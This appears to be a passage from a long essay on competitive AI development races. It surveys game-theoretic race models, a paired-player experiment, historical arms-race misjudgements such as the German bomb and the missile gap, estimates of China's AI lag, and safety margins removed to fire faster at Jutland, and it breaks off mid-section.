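Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, since the smallest difference in score settles the race. In a real race, luck in research also matters, so skipping a week of testing gives a less certain advantage.

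### More firms, and racing at a loss

In the table, five teams take more risk than two. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine the number of competitors more closely. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

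If the industry splits the same total computing power and staff among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from AGI. Above it, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do this "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

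In an invented example, a firm values winning the race at 100, a catastrophe at −100 and another firm's win at 0. If the firm stays out, its rivals run a 60% risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −60. If it joins, the risk rises to 62%, but it has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −52.5. Joining is the better choice for the firm even though it makes the world more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar zone with different mathematics and calls it the "suicide region".

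This supports the description reading from the opening section, in which competition itself causes the harm. An executive could sincerely fear extinction, never praise speed and still race. But the executive would have to believe that the other firms will carry on regardless, and would race even if that belief were mistaken.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors compare several policies, each of which helps only under some conditions. A merger between firms shifts resources from speed to safety but also concentrates power. A government project that puts safety first can make private competitors more careful.

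Limits on computing power are harder to judge. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make catastrophe more likely if the number of firms is above the critical market size, but less likely if it is below, because a firm can then spend more on safety too. A government that restricted chips in a market of two or three firms could therefore increase the danger while slowing progress.

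The remaining policy is for one firm to commit to going slower. If the other firms believe it, they should slow down as well. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), however, when one firm adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound everyone.

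In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that pace. The size of the gap between racing and the common rule therefore depends heavily on a scenario that might be wrong.

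In the model, the companies go too fast because there is a prize for being first and because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. If the risk at full speed is 75%, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the prize accounts for 44%. The rest of the gap would remain even if everybody stopped talking about rivals.

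### Trust in the rival

In all these models, a rival might win. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh also consider, in two papers, whether a rival might stop.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology whose risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has taken it. When the risk is high, each firm would like to stop if the other did. But each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. *Trust* is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational rather than this type.

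When trust is low, every equilibrium leads to certain disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, so each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

This is the most direct formal support for the idea that talk can be dangerous. A change in what each firm believes about the other's character moves them from safety to disaster, even when the technology, the lead and the enmity stay the same. A politician who persuades a company that its Chinese rivals will never slow down is lowering its trust in them. The model does not show that speeches can lower trust, only that the effect on safety would be large if they did.

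The companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can speed up, pause and restart while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as AI gets further ahead of that knowledge. Firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. This conflicts with the "suicide region", where even an existential threat fails to hold firms back. The results differ mostly because of whether one firm's caution can change what the other does. A firm has little to gain by stopping if it thinks its rivals will race regardless, but it has a reason to try pausing if it can see its rival pause and knows that its own pause is visible too.

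This also changes how information affects safety. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot respond to what they see, so news that a rival is close does only harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that can hide their progress for a while find it harder to sustain restraint, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. But in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. At middling levels of trust, a small increase in openness can therefore make things worse, even though a large increase makes them better.

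### An experiment with paired players

Before 2026, there was little direct evidence on how people behave in a race like this. Han and colleagues had modelled AI races since 2020 using evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. Those models suggested that a large prize for coming first can make unsafe development benefit the individual developer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of the game with real people.

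Participants, recruited online and paired at random, each played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

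A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Expected earnings from unsafe play therefore differed widely across the groups. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would end with 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each with a 10% maximum, 27 with a 60% maximum and 7 with a 90% maximum.

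Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players facing a 90% maximum to play more safely than those facing 60%, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

The 10% group was added later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions. The groups also played at different times, and about 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The lower risk may therefore not be why the 10% group chose Unsafe more often.

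The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants in 172 pairs made from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han used these regressions to look for patterns they had not predicted, which makes the results more tentative.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their opponent. In the fullest model, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. In a separate analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the game, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). This smaller estimate could be too low, because some of the recklessness that a pair shares may come from the players copying each other.

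The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Among players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 (*p* = 0.048). That coefficient was −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) when the model left out players' first-round choices. The association also depended on the player's own last move, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. A simpler model that ignores these combinations gives a small coefficient of 0.106, which links being ahead with more Unsafe play, the opposite of the title's claim. Falling behind seems to have mattered for some players in some situations, but the experiment doesn't show much more than that.

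Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, with a coefficient of 0.291 (*p* < 0.05). When the model included the previous round's moves and the race position, the coefficient fell to about 0.2 and was only marginally significant.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. When selection strongly favours higher earnings, the model predicts constant Unsafe play at a 10% maximum risk, copying after an Unsafe start at 60%, and copying after a Safe start at 90%. The model fitted the real choices best with much weaker selection and a lot of random behaviour. They chose the four strategies after seeing the results, so the fit is not an independent test.

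The experiment's main limitation as evidence about speed rhetoric is that it did not vary the wording. Every group read the phrase "technological supremacy", and the instructions differed only in the maximum risk, so the results cannot show whether race talk makes people less careful. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much risk the competition itself added. A test of rhetoric would keep the payoffs the same, describe the game to one group as a race for supremacy and to another as two companies developing a product, and compare how often each group chose Unsafe.

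### When safety helps a competitor win

The models have a similar gap. The modeller chooses the values for lead, enmity and trust, and the mathematics doesn't cover how a real executive arrives at them. A model can start from a false belief as easily as from a true one, but it can't show that a speech caused that belief.

The models also assume that people know how much danger they are accepting. In Armstrong's model, a team that picks a safety level of 0.4 knows this means a 60% chance of disaster. A manager deciding whether to drop a test has no such number, and may believe the test is unnecessary. Armstrong's model also ignores the losers' precautions, although a company in second place can have an accident too.

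Safety work often doesn't slow a company down, but the models depend most on the assumption that it always does. For example, customers want AI that follows instructions and does not delete their files, so a company that makes its product more reliable may sell more of it and have more money for research.

To add this to the two-team model, suppose that a team recovers a fraction *k* of the ground it loses with each unit of safety, so that its score is *c* − (1 − *k*)*s*. The leader's safety level becomes *d*/[*e*(1 − *k*)]. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level rises from 0.4 to 0.8 if the team recovers half the lost ground, and to 1 if it recovers 60%. If the team recovers all of it, it has no reason to skimp on safety, however close the rival or strong the enmity.

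*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same point without algebra. Safety work is hard to separate from improving the product, so fierce competition should produce plenty of it for many kinds of accident. Rare catastrophes are the exception, and the paper argues that leading AI companies are neglecting the research needed to understand and prevent them. Customers can switch products when one keeps making mistakes, but they can't see that a company cut a week from its tests for a disaster that has never happened. For such disasters, *k* is therefore close to zero and the original model applies.

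## When the rival is overestimated: the German bomb, the missile gap and China

In Armstrong's model, a leader that underestimates its lead takes unnecessary risks. The United States underestimated its lead twice in twenty years, first when it feared a German atomic bomb and again when it feared Soviet missiles. Fear of Chinese AI may be another case, although the evidence about China is much better than what the United States had about Germany or the Soviet Union.

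### The German bomb

When Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, he had good reason to worry about Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier. Germany had first-rate physicists such as Werner Heisenberg, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had just seized. All this showed that Germany could start a bomb project, but not that it had started one.

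Germany studied uranium during the war, but Hitler decided against a sprint for the bomb in June 1942, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project that same summer, so Germany dropped out just as the American effort began in earnest.

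Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for a sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems fair, since a German monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible and nobody in Washington could know what was said in Speer's meetings. What happened as better information arrived is harder to defend.

By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. He had already created Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe and seized German laboratories, papers and physicists. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist and saw that the work was still at an early stage. In April 1945 the mission found Germany's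 most advanced reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago more than two years before.

None of this slowed the American project. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

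By then the project had other purposes. Japan was still fighting, and officials would have to justify about $2 billion of spending to Congress. Germany had long since stopped being the obvious target. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode.

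Historians usually name Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year the head of the British team told him that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left on Christmas Eve. As he remembered it, most of those who stayed said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

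The German threat therefore explains the start of the project much better than its end. Rotblat had joined because of Germany, and he left within weeks of learning that it had abandoned its bomb project. Groves learned this at about the same time and carried on. What most of the other workers did proves little, because Groves kept intelligence about Germany from them.

### Three chances in a million

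The Manhattan Project also left a rare record of how much danger people in a race would accept. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to sustain itself, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton.

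The calculation compares how fast fusion adds energy to the air with how fast radiation removes it. A fire can spread only if fusion is faster. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only at extreme temperatures, and air that hot radiates its energy away very quickly. Hans Bethe did the calculation that summer and found that a fire could not spread. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller version and found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental data behind it.

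Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the figure and said that ignition was impossible. The 1946 report contains no such probability, so the number may be Compton's or Buck's way of saying "very unlikely".

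At face value, three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Compton's enmity was below 1 in Armstrong's terms, since he thought a German victory was better than a disaster for everybody. The physicists thought they might be behind the most dangerous regime, and they still checked the worst outcome before going on. This is good evidence against the idea that fear of a rival makes people accept any danger.

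But a very low estimate is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and that the air would then have had a 1% chance of igniting. That alone would add ten chances in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb made a serious mistake in 1954. They overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the roughly 6 they expected.

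People may be less strict about AI than Compton was. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a race could push officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Wang also told Trump in an advertisement to win the "AI war".

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955, American observers at a Moscow air show counted 28 of a new Soviet heavy bomber. By the usual account, ten flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so the observers counted ten of the 18 twice. The US Air Force was soon forecasting hundreds of Soviet heavy bombers, and Congress added roughly $900 million to its budget in 1956. That summer, American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than the Air Force had feared.

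The same thing happened on a larger scale with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that Soviet rockets could reach the United States, but not how many the Soviet Union had. Within months American intelligence agencies thought it could have 500 by the early 1960s. By August 1960 they disagreed openly. The Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 in the middle of 1961, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50.

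These were mostly estimates of what Soviet factories could build. The U-2 had photographed only part of the country, so analysts who found no missiles could not rule out that there were some elsewhere.

That changed after August 1960, when the first Corona spy satellite returned its film. Belfield and Ruhl quote the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that the 1961 intelligence estimate found "exactly four ICBMs", all at one site, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but the United States was ahead on either count.

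John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and learned the truth after taking office, according to The Washington Post's *Decoupling the U.S. from China would backfire*. According to Defense One (2021), those who accused the Eisenhower administration of falling behind included military officials, the arms industry and prominent Democratic senators. The Air Force, which would get most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimate, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained, because boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages was an easy way to look strong.

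The forecasters may have been sincere. An Air Force officer could believe the estimate that suited the Air Force, especially when nobody had photographs to contradict it. But the incentives help explain why the error was so large and why, as Belfield and Ruhl note, officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's dissent.

The correction came early enough to change what the United States built, but the country still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly settled on 1,000 Minutemen because he thought Congress would not accept fewer. The Soviet Union, by then far behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had more than 1,000 ICBMs by about 1970. The United States probably helped cause this Soviet build-up by building missiles to close a gap that did not exist.

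Fear of a surprise missile attack also made the handling of nuclear weapons less safe. Soviet missiles might have destroyed American bombers on the ground with about 15 minutes' warning, so from 1958 the Air Force tested keeping some bombers in the air with live hydrogen bombs on board. By 1961 it was flying them around the clock. In 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain, and two of its four bombs scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares. Another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and the Air Force then ended the flights.

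In this case we can trace the steps from a belief about a rival to an accident. But the missile gap explains why the flights began better than it explains the accidents, because the Soviet Union did have many missiles by 1966. The belief also came from Sputnik and secret estimates, not just speeches, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of rhetoric.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

Intelligence agencies can underestimate a rival too. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949. Groves had expected them to need as long as 20 years, largely because he thought they were short of uranium. Several American physicists had predicted about five years and came much closer.

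Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet scientists. Belfield and Ruhl argue that without the American sprint there would have been no secrets to steal, and the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb so quickly. Stalin also turned a small programme into a crash effort after Hiroshima. The race against Germany therefore helped create the next rival, which the Americans underestimated.

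An official who dismissed every warning about a rival would have been wrong in 1949, when the Soviet Union surprised the United States by testing an atomic bomb. Going faster would not have helped the United States, which already had the bomb, but better protection of its secrets might have delayed the Soviet test by a year or more. The surprise also led to more haste, and in January 1950, four months after announcing the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

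These cases are famous because the estimates were badly wrong, so they can't show how often governments misjudge a rival. They do suggest that a government should ask who made an estimate, what they could see, and whether they were counting weapons or factories.

### How far China is behind

In one respect, AI is easier to assess than Soviet missiles were. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough computing power can run and test the models.

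The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), reached a similar figure of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

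1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. It did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private one that involves rewriting programs in another language, where it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In its own paper, DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, longer than its test results suggested, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

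*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives a much smaller gap of around 3%, citing Bloomberg Intelligence. It adds that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March. The two sources must be measuring different things, because Bloomberg's figure was still about 9% in May. Percentage gaps also understate the leader's advantage when scores are close to 100. On one public science test, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so the odds of a right answer were 9 to 1 for V4 and 24 to 1 for GPT-5.5.

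In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese models as near the frontier, but said that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It was referring largely to *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

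A gap of four to nine months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for models the public can use. The gap between the companies' best internal systems could be different. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, mentions unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that reportedly worry some of their staff, and says Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed.

### What China is aiming for

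The missile forecasters were wrong partly because they assumed the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. Anyone forecasting China's AI development could easily make the same mistake.

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI, but want to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government services, and see robotics as suited to China's manufacturing strengths. Spending plans fit this account. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the United States as running sprints and China a marathon. He adds that self-improving AI does not yet appear imminent in China.

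Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and point out that neither China nor the United States has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They think the tech industry's lobbying resembles earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat that served their interests.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. Public plans would not reveal a secret project, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about reaching AGI. Chan also says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. A company that builds general models for factories may also end up with powerful ones, whatever the government intended. Still, anyone who says that China is racing to superintelligence needs evidence that it intends to build it as well as evidence that it can.

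The argument from rivalry also depends on the rival being less careful. Until recently the record mostly supported this assumption. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside evaluations, and DeepSeek has commissioned a test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. In September the Chinese government added loss of control to its AI safety framework. Tencent and DeepSeek may be doing this for show, but an American company can no longer assume that its Chinese competitors do no safety work.

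### Whether the race has a finish line

Even an accurate estimate of the gap matters only if being first is worth a lot. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that it is not. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but AI, they say, has no such endpoint. A country that gets ahead still has a competitor, and could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling it. If politicians mean that by "winning", Arbel and Tokson think they should say so.

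They also argue that knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has documented Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

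If so, a leader who speeds up also speeds up its followers, and people who argue from rivalry overstate what the leader would lose by slowing down. But some knowledge is hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and practical skill. AI needs the chips those machines make, which may be why Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones since 2023 without passing them.

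They expect no lasting commercial prize because customers can easily switch between models. They admit there are strong arguments on both sides, and a company could still build a lasting advantage in price or reliability.

Their last point, which Ó hÉigeartaigh also makes, is that belief in a race can start one by setting off a security dilemma. The best AI example so far is chips. Chan says that two rounds of American export controls "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Nvidia had more than 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it in 2025. This supports the point only partly, because China had already set ambitious goals for its chip industry in 2014, and it was responding to export controls rather than to talk.

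In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but says this does not show that speed is in their interest. Chess champions could play chess as hard as possible at a tournament that gave prizes only for checkers. Her main analogy is to several cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and seeing other cities pull theirs in does not help anyone find out.

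The distinction matters because people use the race to justify putting others at risk and to dismiss agreements as hopeless. Both uses assume that a player gains by going fast. In the "suicide region" of the race models, going fast can be each firm's best choice even when everyone ends up worse off, so Grace's argument holds only if at least one player would do better by slowing down alone, or if an agreement changes the incentives. The argument still undermines the inference that China's speed proves that speed is wise.

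### If AI can improve itself

Supporters of racing can answer that AI able to improve itself would give the leader a growing advantage. Arbel and Tokson reply that most technologies run into diminishing returns, and that limited supplies of chips, factories and electricity would hold such a system back. They argue that competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. In support, they say China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole US grid has, but Chan says this took four years. Even at the slower pace, China has a clear advantage in electricity.

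However, a lead does not have to be permanent to be decisive. Suppose a follower moves along the same path as the leader but always stays the same number of months behind. If capability, on some scale, doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable. The table uses the shortest, average and longest gaps that Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models:

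| Capability doubles every | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times | 16,384 times |

The doubling times are invented, and nobody knows what a system 128 times as capable could do. But the table shows why a seven-month lead might matter little today and a great deal later. A country could use a short period of overwhelming advantage to do something permanent, such as disarming its rival. This is a serious gap in the argument that there is no finish line. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the US lead may already be widening because American companies are using AI to speed up development.

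The same growth would also make the leader's position more fragile. A thief who copied the model's weights would wipe out the lead at once, and Arbel and Tokson note that AI companies' security is often too weak to keep out a determined state, especially when they are in a hurry. The leader would also have less time to check each new system before building the next. Grace's point about the horse applies here, since the makers would not hold the advantage if the system did not do what they wanted.

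### If the military gap is real

A country can be harmed by falling behind even if nobody ever wins the race. Arbel and Tokson accept this and say an American lead is worth having. A lead of a few months could matter in hacking, where an attacker who finds a flaw first can use it before the defender fixes it. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in July. It performed well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

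The greatest fear is that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, making its nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about this, and that some expect countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The closest precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted four years, far longer than any recent lead in AI. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948, but the United States had only about 50 bombs then, and a larger or more usable advantage might have had more effect.

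A real military gap is a good reason to spend more on defence and to guard model weights closely, but a much weaker reason to skip a safety test. Even the smallest gap that Epoch AI has measured, four months, is more than two months longer than a six-week test. American companies are far closer to one another, and Arbel and Tokson say these companies change places on the leaderboards every month. A company that cannot spare six weeks is therefore more likely to be worried about an American competitor than a Chinese one.

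## Safeguards removed to raise output: British battlecruisers and the Windscale reactor

The loss of a safety margin is easier to trace when the margin was a physical object. Before the Battle of Jutland in 1916, crews of British battlecruisers removed doors that would have helped to keep fire out of their ammunition stores, because they wanted to fire faster. In 1950, staff at the Windscale plutonium works in north-west England shaved metal off the fins that cooled their reactor's fuel, to make the reactor run better without falling behind schedule.

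### Fisher and "speed is armour"

A battlecruiser carried a battleship's guns but was faster and had thinner armour. The first, HMS Invincible, could reach about 25 knots against 21 for the battleship Dreadnought, but its side armour was at most six inches thick, compared with Dreadnought's eleven. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who led the Royal Navy as First Sea Lord from 1904 to 1910 and again in 1914 and 1915, championed the battlecruiser.

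Writers often sum up Fisher's doctrine as "speed is armour". In his 1919 memoir, *Memories*, he wrote, "No brainy man ever sees that speed is armour." He meant this only of ships whose guns also outranged the enemy's, because they could keep hitting the enemy while staying too far away to be hit.

In the passage, Fisher was complaining about the "Hush-Hush" ships, very lightly protected vessels he had ordered in 1915, and he mentioned one of them, the Furious, by name. The naval historian Matthew Wright, in an article for Navy General Board, instead treats the passage as an attack on the battlecruiser Hood. The passage appeared three years after Jutland, so it cannot have influenced the design of the ships Britain lost there.

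Wright is more convincing on why the doctrine was wrong. North Sea mist often hid enemy ships until they were close, and gunners rarely hit anything at extreme range. Battle damage or a fouled hull could slow a ship, and an enemy could always build something faster. At Jutland the British battlecruisers opened fire at roughly 16,000 yards, well within reach of the German guns.

Wright also argues that the Admiralty never accepted Fisher's late view, and that the early battlecruisers had thin armour largely because of compromise and pressure to keep costs down. That weakens the case that a slogan led to their loss. But Fisher had been praising speed for years. In lectures to the Mediterranean Fleet around 1900, he called it "the first desideratum in every class of fighting vessel". In notes for ministers in 1906, he described the Invincible class as fit to fight in line with the battleships,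 and as ships that "thanks to their speed, can drive anything afloat off the seas". This was dangerous for ministers to believe, since ships in the line of battle faced the heaviest shells.

### Why the navy wanted to fire faster

Fisher also told his officers that "whoever hits soonest and oftenest will win", and there was a sound argument for this. MacKay, Price and Wood (2016), in *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, analyse Jutland using a rule that the engineer F. W. Lanchester published during the war. When two fleets shoot at each other from long range and neither has an effective defence,

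fighting strength = effectiveness of each ship × (number of ships)²

A larger fleet fires more shells and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so the number of ships is squared when calculating a fleet's strength. Britain brought 28 modern battleships to Jutland and Germany brought 16. The squares are 784 and 256, so each German battleship would have had to be about three times as effective as a British one to make the fleets equal. MacKay and colleagues therefore think it may have been rational for Britain to save money on armour and build more ships with bigger guns.

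The rule also implies that doubling the rate of accurate fire doubles a fleet's strength, which has the same effect as having 41% more ships. Early hits are especially valuable because a gun knocked out in the first few minutes cannot fire for the rest of the battle.

The British battlecruisers tested this at the Dogger Bank on 24 January 1915. Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty led them in pursuit of a German squadron and they sank one ship, but the rest escaped. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, Beatty decided that his ships had fired too slowly. Ernle Chatfield, captain of his flagship Lion, reported that they should have fired as fast as possible from the start, "regardless of ammunition expenditure".

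Faster firing uses up ammunition sooner. According to Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland*, which draws on the historian Nicholas Lambert, captains therefore loaded far more shells and propellant than the ships' designers had allowed for, with their admirals' agreement. The magazines (the protected stores deep in the hull) could not hold it all. Crews first kept the extra propellant in flame-resistant boxes, but these were cumbersome, so they gradually began stacking it unprotected in the turrets and in the passages outside the magazines. They also removed most of the doors meant to stop a flash of flame, according to Naval Gazing.

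### How a flash reaches the magazine

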